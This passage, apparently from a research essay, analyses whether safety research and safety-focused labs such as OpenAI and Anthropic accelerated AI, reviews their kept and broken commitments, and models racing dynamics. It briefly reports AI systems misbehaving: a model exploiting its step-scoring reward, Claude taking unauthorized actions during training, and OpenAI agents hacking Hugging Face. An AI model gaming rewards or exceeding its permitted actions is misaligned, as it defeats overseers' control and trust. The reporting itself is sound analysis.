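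The Baidu study is less independent than it looks, because Amodei had worked at Baidu and led a 2016 paper on speech recognition, cited by Hestness and colleagues, that had already shown power-law gains from more data. The study also shows that a company can discover a scaling law without acting on it. Baidu knew in 2017 that language models would keep improving with more data, but it didn't build anything like GPT-3 until somebody else had. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had been "among the first believers" that more computing power would keep making models better. If he is right, few people believed this even though there was already evidence for it.

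Google was the strongest candidate to build a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had not. It published the transformer design in June 2017, and anyone could use it. Soon afterwards Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors, proposed that Google abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead. Łukasz Kaiser, a fellow inventor, thought the idea was ridiculous at the time. Another, Jakob Uszkoreit, later said that Google could realistically have had GPT-3 "probably in 2019, maybe 2020", but had failed to act on what it had seen.

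Google was also building its own chatbots. Its LaMDA model, announced in May 2021, followed Meena, a chatbot Google had described before GPT-3 came out. *Google LaMDA LLM* puts LaMDA at 137 billion parameters and describes it as similar to GPT-3 in design and ability. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, explains why the company never released it. The outlet says Google had an equal and perhaps better version of ChatGPT before OpenAI released its own. Even allowing for some pride, Google could clearly build such systems. But its researchers were learning about scale from OpenAI. When The Batch's *AI Transformed* asked Shazeer where ever larger language models would lead, he answered by citing OpenAI's papers.

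The growth of language models before GPT-3 gives a rough idea of the delay. Brown and colleagues list the record sizes, which rose from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion about 20 months later, in early 2020. That is roughly a tenfold increase every nine months. At that rate, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters around November 2020, six months after GPT-3. But the trend would have been slower without OpenAI, because its earlier models helped set the pace and the chip company Nvidia based one of the other models listed on GPT-2.

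More careful estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Cottier used trends in computing power and one researcher's opinion to estimate that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 17 months. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published the two papers, six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a range of 1 to 18 months. These are one analyst's judgements, but they are better grounded than claims that nobody else would have done the work or that everybody was about to.

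The rival closest behind GPT-3 was DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that the people who built Gopher had "already started LLM scaleup" soon after he arrived there from OpenAI in October 2019. He said that they wanted large models for alignment research, and that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push". So the most likely replacement for OpenAI's safety-minded researchers included another one, who had come from OpenAI with much the same idea. DeepMind might have been less than a year behind if Amodei's team alone had abstained. But if everyone who wanted large models for safety research had abstained, the world would have had to wait for people like Shazeer to win their arguments inside Google. That could have taken considerably longer, though Hao's evidence doesn't show how long.

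As with ChatGPT, a delay to GPT-3 would have delayed advanced AI by a shorter time. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months. If a quarter of that carried through to advanced AI, the effect would be about six and a half weeks. This is more than Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT, and far more than RLHF's share of those weeks. The quarter is an invented figure, but even a modest fraction supports Christiano's view that critics have a better case against the language models than against RLHF.

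### Step-by-step rewards

In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and others. It compared two ways to reward a model for solving mathematics problems. *Outcome supervision* rewards a correct final answer, while *process supervision* rewards each correct step. The researchers preferred process supervision partly for safety, since it trains a model to reason in ways that people have checked. A model rewarded only for answers might reach them by reasoning that nobody would approve of. Process supervision also worked better in their tests. They hoped this result would encourage others to adopt it, and they released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

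Others did take up the technique. Researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, soon found a way to label the steps automatically, and Alibaba released models for scoring steps in January 2025. In the same month, DeepSeek published the method behind R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 was the first widely available model of this kind whose developers explained its training in detail, and it learned mostly from whether its final answers were correct. This suggests that reasoning models did not come from the safety technique. DeepSeek had tried process rewards but dropped them because steps were hard to define and judge, and the model learned to exploit the system that scored them.

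OpenAI has published much less about how it trained its first reasoning model, o1, so process supervision may have mattered more there. In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself with DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to write proofs from a second model that graded their rigour. Proofs can't be graded by a final answer alone, so a company working on them would have needed some such method anyway. DeepMind had also compared rewarding reasoning steps with rewarding final answers in a 2022 paper, with Irving among its authors. Without OpenAI's paper, process supervision would therefore probably have been delayed only briefly.

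### AI feedback

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgements in RLHF with judgements by a model that follows written principles. The company wanted a way to supervise models that might one day be too capable for people to check unaided. One of Anthropic's founders recalled that the plan to write a constitution for a language model had sounded "incredibly crazy" at first. Another said the early versions were complicated, until the team realised it could rely mostly on the model's skill at multiple-choice questions.

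Other developers have taken up AI feedback and the constitutional approach. In 2023 Google researchers reported that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for training a model to summarise text. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model describes using the constitutional approach, with V3 voting on its own answers to questions that had no simple right answer. This helped to produce a strong and unusually cheap competitor to American models, an outcome Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted.

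Anthropic probably didn't make this happen much sooner. Christiano recalled that his team at OpenAI had already discussed using a model's own predictions of what people would prefer. Once models could judge answers well, any company spending heavily on human labelling had a reason to try the method. It was also so simple, to its inventors' surprise, that somebody else could easily have found it.

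### Findings about how models work

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, and many hope to detect dangerous reasoning that isn't visible in its answers. In 2022 Anthropic's team described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ana Ruiz" once, an induction head helps the model write "Ruiz" after the next "Ana".

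Later that year, researchers at Stanford tried to design a network that could handle long texts with less computation than a transformer. They used induction as one of two small tests to find out what their designs lacked, then built a new network, H3, that could pass them. One of the researchers, Tri Dao, later designed Mamba with Albert Gu, and they tested it on induction too. By October 2025, IBM had released Granite 4.0, a family of commercial models built mostly from Mamba-type layers.

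This is a clear case of people using a safety team's finding to improve capabilities, but the finding's contribution was small. The Stanford team's other test, which measures whether a network can recall an item paired with a given cue, was older and unrelated to safety research, and it would probably have revealed much the same weakness. The harm is also doubtful, because an efficient new design speeds up AI only to the extent that it outperforms transformers, and most leading models still seem to be transformers.

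The delays in the last three rows below are rough judgements from the evidence above, not measurements.

| Idea | Safety motive | Documented uptake | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws and GPT-3 | Forecasting AI and making RLHF possible | DeepMind, Google, Meta and Chinese companies | Six months to a year, or longer if all safety-minded researchers had abstained |
| Process supervision | Rewarding reasoning that people have checked | Alibaba and DeepSeek, though DeepSeek dropped it for R1 | Short, since DeepMind was doing similar work |
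| AI feedback | Supervising models that people can't easily check | Google and DeepSeek | Probably months |
| Induction heads | Understanding a model's internal computations | The designers of H3 and Mamba | Very short, since a similar test existed |

### The ideas that nobody copied

These cases are on the list because somebody noticed that the ideas had spread. A fair assessment also has to include the large amount of safety research that capabilities researchers ignored.

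In 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the first papers to present the subject in terms that ordinary AI researchers would accept. It helped make the field respectable but was less successful as a research agenda. In Anthropic's conversation, one of the founders said that it had not focused on "the right problems". Other researchers tried to write down human values mathematically, or to define what it would mean for an AI to have little impact on the world. Christiano thought that much of this older work mattered only if learning from human judgements proved too expensive, which it did not. MIRI's private research programme largely failed. The usual histories of how safety researchers sped up AI leave out all of this work.

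Studying only the ideas that spread exaggerates the danger of a typical project. Suppose safety researchers complete 200 projects, of which five are taken up by companies and bring advanced AI forward by 30 days each, while the other 195 have no effect. Someone who studies only the five will think that the average safety project brings advanced AI forward by 30 days, when the real figure is about 18 hours. A young researcher choosing a topic should find that fairly reassuring.

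The field as a whole has less reason for reassurance. If the effects add up, the five projects still bring advanced AI forward by 150 days, however many harmless ones surround them. GPT-3 suggests that very few projects may cause most of the harm. The people who worked on ignored projects can be excused, but those projects can't offset the harm done by the others unless they also made AI safer. Many of the ignored projects didn't, while some of the ideas that companies copied, including RLHF and AI feedback, are among the few that developers use to control their models.

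Looking only at ideas from safety researchers creates another bias, because it makes those researchers seem harder to replace than they were. Most important ideas in AI have near-duplicates, and a history that follows one version can miss the others. For example, someone who traces the scaling-laws paper's influence forward will find a great deal, but will come across the Baidu study only by looking for it.

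Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction. Uptake is easiest to document when companies explain their methods, as DeepSeek did, and the leading American companies now explain much less than they did in 2020. They may be using safety research in ways outsiders can't trace. A researcher could get a better count by picking a year before looking at what became of its safety papers, listing all of them, and asking the engineers who trained later models which ones they had used.

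## Whether safety-minded companies kept their commitments

A company's record is fairly direct evidence of whether good intentions survive financial and competitive pressure, because a company can keep its own promises, while researchers can't control who uses their published ideas. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that good intentions survive. He argues that every emerging technology "bends toward money", so AI companies should not police themselves even if their leaders' concern is genuine. He points out that when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

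A promise says little about a company until keeping it becomes expensive. Several of the promises OpenAI and Anthropic made did become expensive.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

When OpenAI opened in December 2015, its founders said it would work for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By March 2019 they had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they set up a company that could take investors' money and placed it under the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company and had a duty to the mission, not to investors.

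The board used that control in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not have kept most of the employees without him.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after former employees objected and the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. In a restructuring completed in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit still appoints the directors and received about 26 percent of the shares, but the restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. Under those caps,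 someone who invested $10 million at the start could receive at most $1 billion. The founders had designed the cap for the case where advanced AI made OpenAI extremely valuable, which is when it would have mattered most.

Elon Musk's lawsuit over these changes went to trial in the spring of 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The documents do show that the founders, including Musk, were doubting the nonprofit structure within two years of starting OpenAI. In a private note from 2017, Greg Brockman wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and turned to a for-profit structure three months later, "then it was a lie". The founders' emails show that Musk himself had discussed a for-profit company.

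### A promise to stop competing

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

OpenAI has never acted on this clause, though by 2026 it was reasonable to ask whether it applied. Karpf thought Anthropic was ahead, and Amodei expected "powerful AI" in one or two years, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic was not close enough or not careful enough. Nobody outside OpenAI can overrule that answer, so it is hard to say what would break the promise.

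### Twenty percent of the computing power

OpenAI's July 2023 promise is much easier to check. The company announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve how to align superintelligence in four years. The team would get 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had already secured.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year into its four-year project. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it the promised 20 percent.

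OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its supply every year, setting aside 20 units a year for four years would take 80 of the total 1,500, or about 5 percent. If Fortune's report is right, OpenAI didn't set aside even that much. This is the clearest broken promise in the record, and OpenAI never said it had learned anything that made the research less necessary.

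### Early restraint at Anthropic

Anthropic's first costly act was holding back the first Claude in 2022, which no published promise required. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that the company waited about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay hurt it commercially. ChatGPT took the consumer market in the meantime.

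In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on most common tests. This surprised people who believed the company had promised not to push the frontier. Amodei had reportedly told the investor Dustin Moskovitz that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic's *Core views* contains no such promise.

So critics can't show that Anthropic broke a written commitment here, but they can fairly complain that people took jobs or invested because of an assurance the company never put in writing, and that it did little to correct them.

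### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic put a promise in writing, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 was for models that showed early signs of acting autonomously or that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

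Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training, delay release, or both, whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the safety rules for them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's submission to the British government, calls this perhaps the most notable part of the policy and says Anthropic was adopting the rules "unilaterally". According to a footnote, Anthropic would not count other companies' models as part of the background when it judged how much risk a model added. A catastrophic risk from rivals' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one too.

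The policy included an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic has since revised the policy many times.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests due every six months instead of every three; a wider exception if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
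| March 2025 | No more promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; new public risk reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; more power over outside reviews for the trust that helps to oversee the company |
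| May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes are routine. Anthropic (2026) lists among its shortfalls that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Few companies would volunteer this, and a longer interval between tests may well have improved their quality.

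The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied Level 3. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply. A critic later complained that Anthropic still wasn't meeting its own rules, because an executive at one of its cloud providers might be able to copy Claude. An Anthropic employee replied that the company's defences covered people at partner firms with physical access to the machines.

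The same release also provides the best example of a company keeping a commitment. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. They include classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. An early version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 percent, and such filters also block some harmless questions from scientists. Anthropic has kept these protections through every later revision.

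### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations now include strong defences against theft by governments.

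Its main reason is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to add safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund give a second reason. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. They think the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer the third option. They think being honest about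 constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and they value the new risk reports and published safety goals. They were also less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

This is a good defence of the 2026 decision, but it makes the 2023 promise look worse. If well-informed outsiders did not expect Anthropic to pause, the promise had been more useful for Anthropic's reputation than for safety. Williams and Freund add that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also worry that eleven other companies that had adopted similar policies might now follow Anthropic and weaken theirs.

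Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. But one threshold was already close. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the old policy required a formal case that misalignment risks were under control. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

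Anthropic continued to examine the risk. It had already promised a report on possible sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and these reports must cover some models that the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that does this in a structured way. But in most cases Anthropic itself decides whether its report is good enough.

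The new policy includes a narrower promise to delay. If Anthropic has a model that can speed up AI research that much, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply.

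### Costs that Anthropic accepted

In the same week, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War (the Pentagon) to allow the use of Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department announced that it would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit.

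Anthropic told a court that this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand for the time being. The dispute also brought the company admirers and new customers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is the strongest evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss for a principle, although the principle concerned how customers may use Claude, not how fast the company builds Claude's successors.

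In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The company probably gave up some revenue and market share, but the limited release was less of a sacrifice because the model was expensive to run.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), by August Anthropic had a model that appeared to be stronger still and did not plan to release it. The company disclosed this in a risk report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model from the public protects against misuse, but it doesn't slow the company down if its own researchers can use the model to build the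 next one.

Anthropic gave up less by supporting California's SB 53. The law, passed in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing its policy, so some rivals had to do more to comply. The law's most useful effect may be to make promises more binding, since California can fine a developer that ignores its own published rules. But a developer can still rewrite those rules if it publishes its reasons.

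Anthropic's position on federal law seems to have become more demanding during the autumn. The draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden much state law. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

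### The halt of November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", but that AI was now advancing so fast that this was no longer enough and developers had to slow down. Anthropic had already stopped training in some environments to add live monitoring and strengthen the barriers that keep models inside their tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Both companies were responding to embarrassing incidents.

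The larger halt came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. News reports described it in different ways, so Amodei's own statement, which StanislavKrym reproduces, is the best guide:

- Anthropic delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the first and largest stage of training.
- The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January.
- The main purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment.
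- No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. The company had decided to require a higher standard than it could then meet.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. IANS (2026), in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, reports that Anthropic also postponed some product launches.

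One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks of the pause refining them anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The transfer of so many people is better evidence that the company was sincere, since a company is unlikely to move senior staff out of model building for show if it expects to need them back in six weeks.

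The six-week delay is modest given how fast the work is moving. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the evaluation group METR had recently found Anthropic improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continued for a year and all progress stopped during the delay, which overstates the effect, Anthropic would still achieve in the remaining 46 weeks what would have taken about 92 weeks at the old pace.

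Ortutay reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the halt was announced. The rise may have had other causes, since rumours had circulated that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But it at least suggests that Anthropic could still afford a halt of this size after going public. A delay that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers would be a harder test.

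Amodei also proposed a rule limiting how quickly AI can help build better AI. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. As with the policy it adopted in February, the company asks more of the industry than it will do alone.

### Resignations

Leike and Sutskever's departures from OpenAI did not save their team. Leike continued his alignment work at Anthropic, so his leaving mainly changed which company he worked for.

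Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI the same spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and his departure changed more. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would lose him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from them and said it would not take back their shares. Anthropic promises in its 2026 policy that no such agreement will stop its staff from raising safety concerns. Kokotajlo's refusal made it easier for others to speak, but it did not slow OpenAI down.

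Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September may have had more effect, because it came amid wider anger. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic that autumn, some of them because they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. Nolan presents Amodei's proposed waiting period as a response to some of these concerns. But security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic also added to the pressure for one, and nobody can separate their influence from Coxon's.

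Staff who stayed may have achieved as much as those who resigned. When employees of the leading companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow AI, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Fortune reported that some people in the industry saw the later training pauses as a direct result. The most powerful resignation threat in the record is still the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. It worked because nearly everyone at the company joined it and Microsoft was ready to hire them all, which gave them leverage that no group of safety researchers has had.

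### Did the promises bend, or did the companies learn?

OpenAI did not provide the computing power it had promised, and it removed its profit caps. Both fit the cynical view that these companies keep their promises only until the promises get in the way. Anthropic's record fits that view less neatly, because the company paid for its biological safeguards and refused the Pentagon's demands when complying would have been far easier.

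Anthropic says it revised its policy because it had learned more, which is partly true. By 2026 it knew how hard the Level 3 protections were to build, that tests of dangerous abilities were less precise than it had hoped, and that governments were unlikely to impose binding rules on its competitors soon. Any company that took safety seriously would eventually have revised a policy written in 2023.

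Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competition. It already had competitors in 2023, when it wrote that their dangerous models would not excuse its own. Evidence that advanced models were less dangerous would have been a good reason to drop the promise, but Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the most worrying threshold, and six months later it raised its estimate of the risk. It may have been right to change its mind, but it gave up the part of the promise that was meant to hold even if rivals did not follow.

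The promises still in place are mostly about what customers can do with a model, while those that companies dropped would have limited how fast they could build or how much their investors could earn. Anthropic still slows down at times, as it did with the first Claude and again in November, but each time by its own choice. Amodei's latest promise also depends only on Anthropic's own judgment. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

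This makes the company's conduct depend heavily on its leaders' judgement, at a time when they own shares worth fortunes. Someone who trusts them may prefer this, because a rigid rule can force a foolish decision. But someone who joined because of the 2023 promise has lost the one assurance that did not depend on trust. The halt could restore some of that assurance. If Anthropic's safeguards are still inadequate in January and it keeps waiting while OpenAI and Google train their next models, it will have done voluntarily what it no longer promises to do. If it resumes on schedule, outsiders will have to take its word that it has met the new standard.

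## Whether a careful developer slows the race or speeds it up

In 2015 the best-known laboratory trying to build AGI was DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. OpenAI was founded out of distrust of Google, and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI's Sam Altman, so by 2021 there were three such laboratories. Elon Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July he launched another developer, xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence, which promised not to release any product before it had built a safe superintelligence.

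None of these new companies replaced the one its founders distrusted. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), a White House official counts "at least five frontier AI labs" and calls it a blessing that their models keep overtaking one another. The obvious five are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and three of those exist partly because their founders distrusted an existing developer. Without those three, there would probably be fewer frontier developers today, although some of the same people and money would have gone to Google or Meta, and somebody else might have started a company just to make money.

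Anthropic at first tried to limit its effect on the race. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research would be relevant, but not at the front, where it would speed up the race. This is second-hand, but it fits the decision to hold back the first Claude. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* suggests that the company may do most harm by pressuring OpenAI, which has only two or three real competitors, to release models with less safety testing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a similar concern from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

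### Why an extra team makes the others less careful

Two years before OpenAI opened, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how such pressure might operate. A journal published their model in 2016. It has only a few parts:

- Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
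- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and one team thinks about cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster. This extra risk only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The team keeps cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

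s = μ / (e × n)

If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The chance rises to 67 percent with three teams and 80 percent with five. An extra team makes each of the others less likely to win, and therefore less likely to be the one whose reduced safety causes the disaster, but it doesn't change what they gain by reducing safety.

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. If e falls to 0.5, the risk with three teams drops from 67 to 33 percent, and with two teams it falls to zero. In the AI industry, people keep founding companies because they distrust the existing ones, and this distrust increases the risk both by adding teams and by raising e.

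Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, their formula gives a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

They were also surprised to find that teams usually take more risks when they know more about one another. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes more risks than one far ahead. A careful newcomer that climbs to a close second could therefore make the leader take more risks, unless the leader is sure the newcomer would never cut corners on safety to win.

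### Gan's three racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race more like the one between today's companies. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a *takeoff period* that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all of them, but a company that finishes early is more likely to win a large commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5.

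Gan then asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a company will accept it:

Required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, 0.25 percent. κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, the sum is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. If the three chose a single speed to maximise their joint profit, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because one of them would win the prize anyway.

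Each extra company raises the required reduction, from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. This is because each company takes into account a smaller share of the danger its own speed adds, and has one more rival to take the prize from.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
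| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The whole increase from 53 to 81 percent comes from companies speeding up, because Gan assumes that total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. In another version, each company adds a fixed amount of danger. Companies may then slow down as more join, but the overall risk still rises with each one, up to the five that Gan tested.

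One company's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the company cuts to 10 percent instead, the chance falls to 68 percent. These benefits are still large enough that a company that believed the model and cared mainly about catastrophe would slow down even if nobody followed.

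It is less certain that rivals would slow down at all. They would slow in response to a small cut only if the prize is large enough compared with what each company is worth without it. With three companies, the prize has to be more than three times that value, and Gan assumes it is exactly three times. With five companies, it would have to be more than fifteen times that value.

Gan finds that if every company published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This may surprise people who want companies to keep capabilities research secret. But the result depends on every company sharing everything immediately, and real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. When OpenAI published GPT-3, it showed its competitors what they were missing, and they had no duty to share anything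 in return.

### What a safer newcomer would have to achieve

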